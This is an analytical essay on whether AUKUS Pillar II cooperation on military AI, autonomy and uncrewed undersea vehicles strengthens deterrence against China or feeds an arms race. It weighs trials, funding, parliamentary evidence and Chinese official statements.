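# Does AUKUS Pillar II cooperation on military AI strengthen deterrence or fuel an arms race?

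## What Pillar II is and what its AI work consists of

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders announced it on 15 September 2021. The first of its two parts, Pillar I, is to give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and it takes most of the money and public attention. According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), the three defence ministers welcomed a simpler version of the plan on 30 May 2026, in which Australia would buy three Virginia-class submarines already in American service instead of a mixture of new and used boats. Britain and Australia are also working on a new class, the SSN-AUKUS.

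Pillar II covers joint work on advanced military technology, including AI and autonomy, and has no single end product. The Australian Department of Defence describes Pillar II's mission as getting advanced capabilities to the three militaries faster, "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", and expects the work to help them operate together better.

The three countries formed the pact to counter China's growing influence in the Indo-Pacific, according to the British military broadcaster Forces News. Their officials say the technology work is a deterrent, while Chinese officials say the pact feeds an arms race. Some arms-control critics worry more about how autonomous weapons would behave in a crisis than about the number of weapons.

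### The list of technologies and the export licences

In 2021 the leaders named four fields for joint work: cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies, and undersea capabilities other than the submarines. In April 2022 they added hypersonic weapons (missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) and defences against them, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing, which brought the total to eight. By then "AI" had become "AI and autonomy". Innovation and information sharing are ways of working more than technologies, and the Australian Department of Defence omits them from its current list of six areas.

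American export law made it hard to share any of this. Under the US arms-trade regulations, a company needs a government licence to send a foreign engineer the technical data for a weapon, even when the engineer works for a close ally. The rule causes more trouble for software than for submarines, because developers may retrain a model many times while waiting for one licence. From 1 September 2024 the US State Department exempted most such transfers between approved companies and agencies in the three countries, and Australia and Britain changed their own rules to match.

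The exemption excludes a list of technologies, for which exporters still need a licence. The Australian Submarine Agency reported that at the May 2026 meeting the ministers supported narrowing that list, so nearly two years on the partners still regarded it as too long.

### How one weapon can deter and provoke

Deterrence means preventing an adversary's action by making it expect failure or unacceptable harm. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished these two approaches around 1960. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that its attack will fail. Deterrence by punishment convinces it that the losses from retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. Both depend on what the adversary believes, so a finished weapon deters no one if nobody has heard of it, and even a planned weapon can deter a little if the adversary takes the plan seriously.

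An arms race is a build-up in which each side expands or improves its forces in response to the other. The response is the main thing to prove, because two countries can arm at the same time for unrelated reasons. The security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950, can lead to such a race. In this dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and a defender's weapons look the same as an attacker's.

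*Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026) lists sea mines among the loads that the country's new underwater drones could carry. If these drones can mine a strait without risking a crew, a Chinese planner considering whether to send an invasion fleet through it has to expect losses and may advise against going, which is deterrence by denial. But the same drones could mine the approaches to Chinese ports, and the planner can't tell from the drones themselves which use is intended. The planner therefore also asks for minehunters, seabed sensors and more drones.

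In this story the invasion never happens, and both navies end up with more weapons than before. The drone has deterred the invasion and also fed an arms race. Both answers to the title question can therefore be true, because China can refrain from invading while it builds more weapons. They conflict only if the build-up grows large enough to cancel the original deterrent effect, or if fear makes one side attack sooner.

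### Target recognition in the air and on land, 2023 to 2024

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory led the first AI trial in England in April 2023. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for military targets as a swarm, a group of machines that coordinate their movements. The AI was a target-recognition model, trained on example images to identify objects such as tanks. Such models do badly when a scene differs from their training images, for instance in unfamiliar terrain or when a target is camouflaged.

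The British Ministry of Defence announced two firsts, the retraining of models while drones were in flight and the exchange of models between the three countries. Retraining in flight roughly means adding new examples to a model's training and loading the corrected version onto a drone in the air, so that an enemy who changes its camouflage has hours instead of months before the model can recognise it again. Exchanging models allowed software from one country to run on another's drone. Such exchanges need common technical standards, and the licence exemption later made them easier.

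Both results concern adaptation and sharing. The ministry published no detection rates or false alarm counts to show how well the models recognised targets. The announcement covered finding and tracking targets, but not attacking them. Another trial, in Australia in late 2023, subjected robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, including interference with their navigation signals. This was closer to wartime conditions, but the purpose was to find weaknesses, and the partners did not publish how many they found.

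The second strand of AI work is finding submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, floating devices that radio underwater sound back to the crew. In December 2023 the defence ministers said that the partners would use common AI algorithms, on the P-8A and other systems, to process data from each other's sonobuoys. The software is meant to sift through far more sound than a few operators could listen to and point them to the parts worth attention. Of everything in Pillar II's AI programme, this work bears most directly on deterrence by denial, because an attacker relies on its submarines being hard to find. It is also the part outsiders can check least, because navies keep sonar performance secret and nothing in the public record shows how many more submarines crews find with the software than without it.

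In 2024 the partners again tested AI-equipped drones from the three countries together, at a British airbase. The software searched for targets on the ground and passed what it found across a shared network. Officials stressed that this shortened the time between spotting a target and responding to it, but they did not publish how much time it saved or how often the software misidentified targets. The trial showed that the three countries' systems could work in one network, but it did not test whether they could do so against an opponent who jams the links.

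### Maritime Big Play

Since then the main focus has shifted to the sea. In a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play, the three navies try out uncrewed vehicles together. Most of the published results concern remote control and communications, which a fleet of drones needs but which are not AI of the kind tested in the 2023 trial.

The best-known result comes from Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, when personnel in Australia operated the Excalibur, a large underwater drone that was in the United Kingdom. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that a British commodore called it "a big step forward" in using such systems interchangeably with Australia. The trial showed that one ally can control another's vehicle from the other side of the world, but it provided little evidence about autonomy, because people were steering. Other trials that year were similar. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to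 build on last year’s successes* (2026) describes a test in which the partners and Japan launched an aerial drone remotely from thousands of kilometres away and used it to collect targeting data. Personnel in Portugal tried out ways of commanding several kinds of crewless vehicle. For 2026 the Royal Navy set out three aims: shared command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomy, and a simulated environment for testing. Since the partners were still working towards a common baseline in 2026, they did not yet have an autonomous fleet.

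Two other Pillar II activities, alongside Big Play, show how much the word "uncrewed" covers. In Project Scylla, a submarine in the Mediterranean launched underwater vehicles through a torpedo tube and recovered them, according to the Royal Navy (2025), which wants them for reconnaissance, communications and seabed warfare. Exercise Lanternfish consisted of six weeks of seabed-protection drills off south-western Australia and in the United States. British divers used a small, remotely controlled submersible to look for mines, while their colleagues sent out another vehicle, the Gavia, which completed some of its missions "independent, unaided". The Royal Navy (2026) explained why such work matters by citing a covert Russian submarine operation around the UK earlier that year, so the British have Russia in mind as well as China.

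The most recent Big Play took place off Southern California in October 2026 and used crewed and autonomous systems together, as Singsit reported in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026). Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which carries a British government release, describes some of the software involved, from two British companies. SEA's planning tool predicts how well sound will carry messages under water in given conditions. DAS's software coordinates fleets of underwater drones by letting them divide tasks among themselves with less central direction. Normally a control centre assigns the tasks, but radio hardly penetrates seawater and an enemy can disrupt the links that remain.

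Of the Big Play systems described in public, this one comes closest to a group of machines making its own decisions. The company says the system decides which vehicle takes which task. In its description, the company does not mention choosing targets or say whether the software learns from data or follows rules written by its engineers.

### The signature project

At the Singapore meeting on 30 May 2026, the ministers announced the first signature project under Pillar II, which covers payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs). A UUV is an underwater drone, steered remotely or by its own software. Its payload is whatever it carries to do a job, such as a sensor, a mine or a torpedo. Each country still buys its own vehicles, but the partners want to develop equipment that fits all three fleets, so that a British drone could carry an American weapon or an Australian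 sensor.

The Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists these purposes: protecting seabed infrastructure (mainly cables and pipelines), surveillance and reconnaissance, strike, logistics, fighting submarines and surface ships, mine countermeasures, electronic warfare, and manoeuvre in contested coastal waters. A vehicle with interchangeable payloads can both guard a cable, which is about as defensive as military work gets, and carry out strikes. This makes it a clear case of Jervis's problem of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones. In October 2026, the Australian Defence Ministers revealed payload work for three uncrewed vessels, including the underwater drones Ghost Shark and Speartooth. Their examples of payloads were supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones. Some of the payloads were to be used in that month's Big Play, but the ministers did not say which.

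How much money is behind the project is harder to pin down. Neither the Australian Submarine Agency nor the Australian Department of Defence attached a sum to it when they reported the announcement, and there is none in the UK Government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The figures in circulation belong to other things:

- Four companies, DAS and SEA among them, share £3 million from a British innovation challenge for the command, control and teaming of undersea systems, according to the UK Government.
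- Three Australia-based companies received A$6.2 million in the Australian round of the same challenge, as Singsit reported in *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts* (2026).
- Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over a decade on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare, of which A$1.7 billion is for Ghost Sharks. This is national money, and the Defence Ministers describe the payload work as complementing the signature project.

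The first two sums are tiny by the standards of naval procurement. The third covers a fleet that Australia is buying for itself, so it overstates the size of the AUKUS project.

Delivery is due to start in 2027, and the UK Government expects the first capabilities to be in service by then. That is a short deadline for a weapon, and the UK Defence Journal reported that the Royal Navy has been sounding out suppliers for an "AUKUS Signature Payload Programme" before setting any requirement. The date is most plausible for payloads that already exist and need only be fitted to a new vehicle.

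### The Excalibur firing

One such test took place on 13 September 2026 at a British underwater range in Scotland. The Royal Navy's experimental drone submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, a weapon for sinking ships and submarines. MSubs built the 12-metre, 19-tonne drone in Plymouth, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before.

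The US Navy described the firing as a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo, as Allison reported in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (2026). Its engineers wanted to show that the torpedo fits the drone mechanically, draws power from it and exchanges data with it. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) calls the test a "historic live firing", which readers could easily take to mean that the torpedo carried a live warhead. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said that the test validated a vision of "true interchangeability", which is a fair claim for this one weapon and vehicle.

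The engineers did not set out to prove that the drone could find a target or decide to attack it. Some of the harder questions are left to the next stage, Project CUTLASS, which will use a different drone, Anduril's Dive-XL. Naval Today lists command-and-control arrangements (who gives the order) and "tactical employment scenarios" (how a navy would use the drone in a fight) among the project's subjects.

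The firing is also less closely tied to the signature project than the publicity implied. Officials have presented it as a milestone for the project, but Rafidiarimanda (2026), who writes a newsletter on the pact, notes in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that a US Navy office approved the underlying work in February, three months before the ministers announced anything. The test was a first for the AUKUS allies, but Ukraine had already used armed underwater drones against the Russian fleet, according to Rafidiarimanda.

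### Whether the payloads involve AI

The governments' own descriptions of the signature project's payloads do not support the label "AI-enabled", which some commentators use. The Australian Submarine Agency's account of the announcement, the UK Government's release and the Australian Department of Defence's report do not mention AI. The department's overview of Pillar II lists "autonomy and artificial intelligence" as one of the six general areas but does not connect it to the payloads. The Prime Minister's Office did mention AI when it announced the Excalibur firing, but in reference to a new British-American partnership on AI and autonomy, which is to build on technology from AUKUS and does not include Australia.

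The press release does not mention AI, but that is weak evidence that the drones lack it. A drone that spends days out of radio contact needs software that can steer, avoid obstacles and interpret sonar without an operator, and engineers now often use machine learning to interpret sonar. The £3 million challenge, whose winners the British government announced alongside the project, was about teaming and control, which are forms of autonomy. The vehicles or their sensors therefore probably use some AI. But the official descriptions of the project and of the Excalibur firing do not establish that AI selects what a payload attacks, which would make one of these drones an autonomous weapon.

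## The case that it deters, and whether the capability exists

In their opening remarks in Singapore on 30 May 2026, only one of the three AUKUS defence ministers claimed that the signature project would deter anyone (Australian Department of Defence, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026). John Healey, then Britain's Defence Secretary, said the project would help the allies "to detect, to deter, and to deal with threats", including threats to undersea cables and pipelines. He also said that their joint work strengthened deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, the Euro-Atlantic and the High North. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, said the new payloads would help to "maintain our collective advantage" at sea. Richard Marles, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister and Defence Minister, spoke of "real money" for equipment that the three forces would have the next year.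 None of the three mentioned China or AI.

Officials had made the claim before. In December 2025 Hegseth said AUKUS showed "a deterrent effect that we all want", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Concern US would pull back from AUKUS abandoned after review*. Two months later the Royal Navy said it would keep using crewless systems that year "to deter threats above, on and below the water". Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British Prime Minister's Special Representative on AUKUS, went further in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), telling MPs that the pact deters "in its own right" because of the signal it sends.

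These statements give the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. Sarah Tzinieris, a researcher at King's College London, supplies a way to fill them in. In RUSI's *Implications of Advanced Capabilities Within the AUKUS Pact on Deterrence*, she recalls the classic view that deterrence depends on capability, credibility and communication. Applied to Pillar II, that gives an argument with three premises:

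1. Capability: shared AI and autonomy give the three forces a real military advantage.
2. Credibility: China believes that they would use it.
3. Communication: China understands what they are trying to deter.

Tzinieris, who is sympathetic to Pillar II, expects its technology to arrive well before the new submarines and thinks it may matter more than they do.

### Trials, contracts and equipment in service

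The Australian Department of Defence says in *AUKUS advanced capabilities* that Pillar II "is generating military advantage". British MPs tested that sort of claim at a hearing on 2 December 2025, transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025). Jesse Norman, a Conservative, asked whether Pillar II had created any product recognisable as a completed task. Air Marshal Tim Jones, a deputy chief of the defence staff, cited launching drones from a submarine and controlling Excalibur remotely from Australia, but conceded that "we are not scaling these things yet".

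Jones also said that the AI and autonomy programmes had produced 10 contracts worth £13 million, and that an electronic-warfare challenge had produced £2 million more. At the same hearing Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, put Britain's commitment to autonomy as a whole at £4 billion. The £13 million is about a third of one per cent of that, though the two sums cover different periods and kinds of work. It is enough to pay for experiments but too little to buy a fleet.

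Another MP, Labour's Fred Thomas, objected to counting the remote-control trial as a success. The British drone and its Australian counterpart were "two different platforms made by two different companies", he said, and the partners had once promised to develop things together. Jones, who had already told Norman that the team working on these technologies credited Pillar II for its progress, replied that the most advanced collaboration often happens "under the bonnet". Thomas has a point about the original promise, but who built the drones hardly matters for deterrence. Two different drones run by one control system would trouble a Chinese planner about as much as two identical ones. The admission about scale weakens the officials' case more, because a planner can safely ignore a handful of experimental vehicles.

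In its *8th Report* (2026), published on 28 April 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee wrote that progress on Pillar II "has been inadequate and it is rapidly losing credibility" (reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report*, 2026). The MPs still thought Pillar II could prove "transformative", according to GB News' *Aukus submarine deal under threat due to UK's 'dwindling political leadership'*. Their evidence came from officials, companies, and visits to Washington and Australia. It is good evidence about delivery but much weaker evidence about how well any particular system works, and a secret system could be better than the MPs knew.

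The submarine-hunting software may be the nearest thing to a working AI capability that Pillar II has, though the software's performance is secret. When Lovegrove listed the areas where Pillar II had made progress, he put sonobuoys first and mentioned work on AI and on sharing data between the buoys.

Lovegrove blamed the shortage of other results on a failure to concentrate on "a sufficiently small number of projects being properly funded". He said that the technologies named in 2021 were immature at the time and that officials had since collected too many ideas. *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, a 2025 paper from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, instead called the effort "a solution in search of a problem", because the partners had picked technologies before settling which military needs to meet. A shorter list of projects would fix the problem Lovegrove describes,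 but by the centre's reasoning it could still fail if the partners drew it up in the same way.

*AUKUS Pillar Two*, a 2023 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, looked to electronic warfare and command and control for quick gains and treated AI as a long-term prospect. It warned that engineers struggle to predict how an AI model will fail, and that linking the model to other systems makes this harder, so the partners needed common standards and testing early. According to the brief, the allies were far from working as one force even with conventional equipment. At an air base in Florida, American engineers and a laboratory serving Australia and Britain both reprogrammed the electronic-warfare systems of F-35 fighters, but regulations made it extremely difficult for them to collaborate. Australian ground crews could not refuel or rearm an American F-35.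 The 2024 export exemption lowered one such barrier, but it did not by itself give allied engineers access to classified American material.

Military advantage also depends on what rivals can do. Tzinieris cites a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in which China led in 19 of 23 technologies relevant to Pillar II. The tracker measures high-impact research, not weapons in service, but its results fit better with the three countries trying to keep up than with their being ahead.

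### The defenders' reply

Healey did not dispute the critics' account of the past. "We talked too much and delivered too little", he said in Singapore, but he added, "That has now changed". Defenders of Pillar II can point out that the MPs' committee reported a month before the signature project existed, so it could not take the project into account.

The project differs from what came before, first in its funding. The official releases gave no sum, but in his speech Healey promised more than £150 million from the British government, over ten times the value of the AI and autonomy contracts that Jones had listed. He did not say over how many years, and Hegseth and Marles gave no figures for their countries' shares. The project also fits most of Lovegrove's description of a good Pillar II project: useful to all three countries, seriously funded, and usable by the forces soon.

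It also resembles a proposal in the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*, which recommended applying existing or nearly ready technology to urgent military problems. One of its options was an AUKUS version of Replicator, an American programme to field large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose. The signature project also builds on existing technology, by equipping drones that the three navies are already buying. However, the ministers did not say in Singapore how many payloads there would be, although Replicator's purpose was to field drones in large numbers.

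The British government's position was similar to Healey's. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS*, it said it had accepted Lovegrove's recommendations, including a more focused Pillar II, and that the resulting actions were "all either complete or well underway". When asked about the committee's report on 8 June, Jarvis (2026), in *AUKUS*, promised "pace, focus and significant investment" and a full response later. The formal reply appeared on 9 July as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026).

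None of this puts equipment in service before 2027, and September's torpedo firing was a proof of concept. Bryce Barros, a defence fellow at ASPI, published *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* with the institute on 3 December 2026, after both the announcement and the firing. He credits the partners with useful arrangements for cooperation but argues that a successful experiment "does not, by itself, put capabilities in military users' hands". He recommends that they start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or different tactics would solve it, and fund experiments only for whatever they can't solve that way.

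Barros also proposes two measures of success. The first is performance against requirements that the three forces have agreed, which outsiders can't assess because the partners have published neither the requirements nor the results. The second is the time from an agreed need to the first equipment in service. Just before Christmas 2024, Lovegrove recommended concentrating on fewer projects. Ministers announced the first project 17 months later, and deliveries are due from 2027. Even if they arrive on time, they will come at least two years after his recommendation, although the project was chosen partly because it would be quick.

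Apart from the sonobuoy software, the case for deterrence depends mostly on capabilities expected in 2027 or later. These could still help deter Beijing now if Beijing believes the equipment will arrive and the allies will use it.

### The American review of 2025

"Credibility" has two meanings in this debate. The MPs who said Pillar II was losing credibility were worried about Washington, where their visit had left them in "no doubt" that time was running out. In deterrence theory, credibility means that the adversary believes the allies would act. AUKUS contains no promise to fight together, but Tzinieris thinks it "embodies a commitment to act in unison". How firm that commitment looks to Beijing depends above all on the United States, which spent several months in 2025 deciding whether it still wanted the pact.

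The Trump administration said in June that it had begun a formal review of AUKUS, led by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and a long-time critic of the pact. Observers at first expected the review to take 30 days, but in July the Pentagon postponed the result to the autumn, according to USSC's *American AUKUS review to take months*. Australians worried mainly about submarines. Monash Lens' *AUKUS under scrutiny* (2025) explained that the Americans might decide not to supply the Virginia-class boats that Australia wanted as a deterrent to China, a danger that Britain's own reviews of the pact had never posed.

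The tone improved in October. John Noh, Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top Indo-Pacific post, told senators the review was a "brass-tack" look at the realities facing the pact and its fit with "America First", The Japan Times (2025) reported. Trump endorsed AUKUS at the White House on 20 October, and his Navy Secretary, John Phelan, said the review was meant to clear up "ambiguity" in the original plan, according to the Office of Congressman Joe Courtney's *ICYMI* (2025). The Pentagon confirmed on 4 December that it had finished the review. An American official said it had looked for ways to put the deal on the "strongest possible footing", according to Reuters' *US says Pentagon review sees opportunities to strengthen AUKUS submarine deal* (2025).

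Officials' public comments about the review were almost all about Pillar I. In Breaking Defense's *Official signals changes to Taiwan military aid, potential AUKUS alterations*, Noh talked about making the submarine plan more sustainable. Lovegrove named slow American submarine production as one of the main subjects, and Healey said the focus had been on "the submarine pillar one program". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review* (2025) described the endorsement as also covering the sharing of critical technologies, but that may describe the pact more than the Pentagon's findings.

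The American review was mainly about submarines, but it helped to hold up Pillar II decisions about drones and software. Lovegrove told the committee on 19 November that officials had cut the list to, he thought, four proposed areas, which he could not name because they were classified. The Australians had agreed to them and the Americans were considering them. Asked how to speed Pillar II up, he said "we really need to wait" for the American review. Pollard said much the same two weeks later. Meanwhile, companies were spending their own money guessing what the three governments would want, as the MP Ian Roome complained in UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*.

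The defence ministers met in Washington a few days after the US review ended. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) has a single sentence on Pillar II, about faster delivery "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives". This moved away from the research agenda of 2021. The review may only have confirmed a change that was under way, since Lovegrove had already told MPs that a Pillar II project should ideally be something that forces could use "as soon as possible".

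The documents that would settle this are not public. When the Pentagon completed its AUKUS review, it did not release the findings, according to Exchange Monitor's *Pentagon completes AUKUS review, says agreement can move ‘full steam ahead’* (2025). But Wilson's *Pentagon's AUKUS review concludes with endorsement of agreement, lawmaker says* (2025) reported that members of the House Armed Services Committee had read them. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth, counterparts praise AUKUS ‘commitment’ after Pentagon review* reported that the Pentagon did not answer questions about possible changes to the pact. In April 2026 British MPs were still asking for a public version of Lovegrove's review. Outsiders also cannot tell whether his four areas included undersea payloads or AI.

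For half a year, Beijing could reasonably hope that AUKUS would collapse. Then the US president, who had inherited the pact from an opponent and put a critic in charge of reviewing it, decided to keep it. By then the government had changed in all three countries since 2021, and each new government had stayed in the pact. This is decent evidence that the partnership will last, but much weaker evidence that the three would go to war together, since a government can want to sell submarines and share software without having decided what it would do in a war over Taiwan.

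Lovegrove told MPs that countries that wish Britain ill "do not like AUKUS" and would like it to slow down, stop or fail. If he is right, they take the pact seriously. But a government would dislike a pact that provoked it as much as one that deterred it, so their hostility doesn't show whether AUKUS deters or provokes them.

### The British-American AI partnership

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. It is meant to bring together the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to speed up what the Prime Minister's Office called "trusted, interoperable capabilities that enhance deterrence". Readers could easily take it for part of Pillar II, because Burnham announced it together with the Excalibur firing and said it would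 build on AUKUS technology.

The British-American partnership on defence AI is separate from AUKUS, and no Australian body is among the named participants. It is better described as a further step after a British-American technology agreement of 2025, which is how the Chinese military newspaper 中国国防报 (China Defence News) presented it in *英美拟构建AI防务伙伴关系* (2026). *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) pairs it with another bilateral deal, signed in August, which lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Pillar II now has its own project in undersea drones, but Britain made these two deals, its most prominent military AI agreements of 2026, outside AUKUS and without Australia. This makes Pillar II look less like the place where the allies will build their military AI, though it doesn't show that anyone shut Australia out of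 existing work, and the results may still reach Australia through Pillar II.

Britain depends on American technology, and Cole and Wilkinson also report a worry in Westminster that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable equipment it has supplied. They do not claim that such a switch exists. If one did, the credibility of a British threat to use the equipment would depend on Washington's willingness to let it run.

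### What the pact is meant to deter

Tzinieris's main objection is that the partners have never adequately defined the pact's deterrent value or formally stated what she sees as its central aim, containing China. An adversary may therefore mistake a deterrent measure for "a prelude to offensive measures".

Later statements support her point about the vagueness. The leaders did not mention China in their public remarks at the Washington meetings of December 2025, which the Washington Examiner found curious. Pollard told MPs that AUKUS was "designed not against one particular nation", moments after the committee's chair said everyone knew it was about China. The governments have reasons for not naming China. Lovegrove called it "an absolutely critical trading partner", and he wanted the British public to think of AUKUS as protection for Europe's waters too.

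How much the vagueness weakens deterrence depends on whether the partners are threatening punishment or denial. A threat of punishment requires the adversary to know which actions would trigger it. Denial needs less explanation, because a Chinese planner would count the likely losses in a mined Taiwan Strait whether or not a minister had mentioned Taiwan. But the planner does need some idea of what the drones can do. The partners publicise their firsts but keep performance secret, which protects the equipment from countermeasures but makes its deterrent value depend on the planner's guess about how well it works.

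The danger of misreading is harder to answer. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of modern deterrence theory, pointed out in the 1960s that a threat works only alongside an assurance, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Pollard tried to give such an assurance when he called AUKUS "a defensive programme, not an offensive one". Two weeks earlier, before the same committee, Lovegrove had praised the nuclear-powered submarine as Britain's "most potent offensive and deterrent platform" short of nuclear weapons, because it can secretly threaten an enemy's assets from far away. He was talking about Pillar I, but the payloads for Pillar II's signature project are also intended partly for strike. Chinese planners can read both transcripts, and a cautious one will prepare for the submarine Lovegrove described.

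Tzinieris suggests that the partners may come to state their security postures more clearly. Saying that Pillar II exists to stop an invasion of Taiwan would give China the clear line it now lacks, but would also push Britain and Australia towards a commitment to Taiwan that both governments have avoided.

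## The case that it fuels an arms race, and the question of new members

If Chinese planners mistake an allied deterrent for preparation to attack, they have a reason to arm against it. Chinese officials say AUKUS is setting off this kind of build-up. They usually also accuse it of spreading nuclear technology, but that accusation concerns the submarines, not AI.

### What Beijing objects to

In April 2022 the three countries announced joint work on hypersonic weapons, a Pillar II technology. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said this would "increase the risk of nuclear proliferation and intensify the arms race", The Canberra Times reported. *Fortress AUKUS* (Tzinieris and Leoni, 2025) notes that China's mission to the United Nations repeated the arms-race charge in March 2023, after the partners published their submarine plan. In February 2024, a day after Australian officials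 briefed New Zealand on Pillar II, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said AUKUS had "triggered arms races", according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Wrong path’: China warns New Zealand over Aukus security cooperation*.

China objected three more times in April 2024, when the partners were considering work with Japan. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry warned of an arms race in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘gravely concerned’ about reports Japan could join Aukus security pact*, as did the Chinese embassy in London in CGTN's *Chinese embassy urges U.S., UK and Australia to stop forming exclusionary blocs*. Wu Qian of the defence ministry complained about "exclusive groupings" and alliances aimed at China in China Daily's *China expresses concerns over expansion of Australia-UK-US pact in Asia-Pacific*, but didn't use the phrase "arms race". In October 2025, the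 day after Trump endorsed the pact, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said China opposed anything that "exacerbates the arms race", TRT World reported.

News about Pillar II prompted five of these seven statements, but none of the quoted remarks mention AI. Guo came closest by referring to "other cutting-edge military technologies". Some charges also fit Pillar II poorly. The embassy said cooperation with Japan on Pillar II would raise the risk of nuclear proliferation, although Pillar II shares no reactors or nuclear fuel. Spokespeople seem to be repeating a standard formula, so their statements are poor evidence of how Chinese planners rate the allies' software.

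Chinese critics have argued the case against the submarines in much more detail. In 2022 two Chinese arms-control and nuclear-industry bodies published a long report on the proliferation risk. China has also pressed the issue at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, since 2021. In September 2026 Britain was still replying there on behalf of the three partners, under an agenda item about the transfer of nuclear materials, in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

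Chinese commentators show the same preference. Jin Yinan, a retired major general, discussed the coming deployment of an American submarine to Australia in China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026). He expects a regional arms race because other countries, above all Japan, may want nuclear-powered submarines of their own. He does not discuss AI, and he expects Australia's neighbours, not China, to arm. Tzinieris and Leoni report a criticism that fits Pillar II better. They cite the scholars Guihua and Feng for the view that China sees the West's recent pacts as a joint effort to block its technological progress and military modernisation. On that view, sharing technology threatens China even before it produces any weapons.

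### From accusation to argument

A complaint from Beijing is not yet an arms race. For Pillar II to be fuelling one, three things have to be true:

1. China sees Pillar II as a threat.
2. China responds with forces that it would not otherwise have built.
3. The partners respond to those forces in turn.

The official statements give some support to the claim that China feels threatened, and Tzinieris and Leoni write that China "perceives AUKUS as aggressive". But Zhang was addressing New Zealand, and Mao and the embassy were addressing Japan, while both countries were considering whether to take part. Such warnings might discourage them even if the Chinese military did not feel threatened, so Beijing had another reason to issue them. Tzinieris and Leoni add that Beijing objects to several overlapping American partnerships, which makes it hard to say how much of its concern comes from AUKUS,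 let alone from Pillar II. It is reasonable to accept that China regards the pact as hostile and Pillar II as part of it, but how much the AI work adds to its concern is unknown.

### Whether China has built anything in reply

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes one claim that would support the arms-race argument. He writes in *AUKUS Pillar II* (2024) that China and Russia have been cooperating on nuclear-powered submarines in response to Pillar I. Even in this case the cause is uncertain, since China was developing new nuclear submarines long before AUKUS was announced in 2021. Tzinieris and Leoni (2025) found that Beijing had issued warnings about AUKUS but had not yet made "any notable interventions".

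The timing suggests that Pillar II did not start China's pursuit of military AI. China's government published a national AI plan in 2017 that covered military uses, and its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards an "intelligentised" form. On 1 October 2019, almost two years before the AUKUS announcement, China paraded a large underwater drone, the HSU-001, through Beijing. In 2021, shortly before the pact existed, engineers at Harbin Engineering University described a 2010 test in which an underwater drone found a dummy submarine and fired an unarmed torpedo at it without human guidance.

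China did show larger underwater drones at its parade in September 2025, four years after the AUKUS announcement. They could be partly a response to Pillar II, but not to its signature project, which the ministers announced eight months after the parade. The US Navy is a more likely influence. In February 2019 it gave Boeing the contract to build the Orca, a very large underwater drone, so both navies were already developing such vehicles before Pillar II began.

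The sums of money involved also make Pillar II an unlikely cause. The partners have not published a total budget for it, but some of the parts are known:

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy contracts under Pillar II, as given to British MPs | £13 million | up to December 2025 |
| Britain's pledge for the signature project | more than £150 million | not stated |
| Chinese military purchases of AI, outside estimate | more than $1.6 billion | one year, about 2020 |
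| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | fiscal year 2026 |

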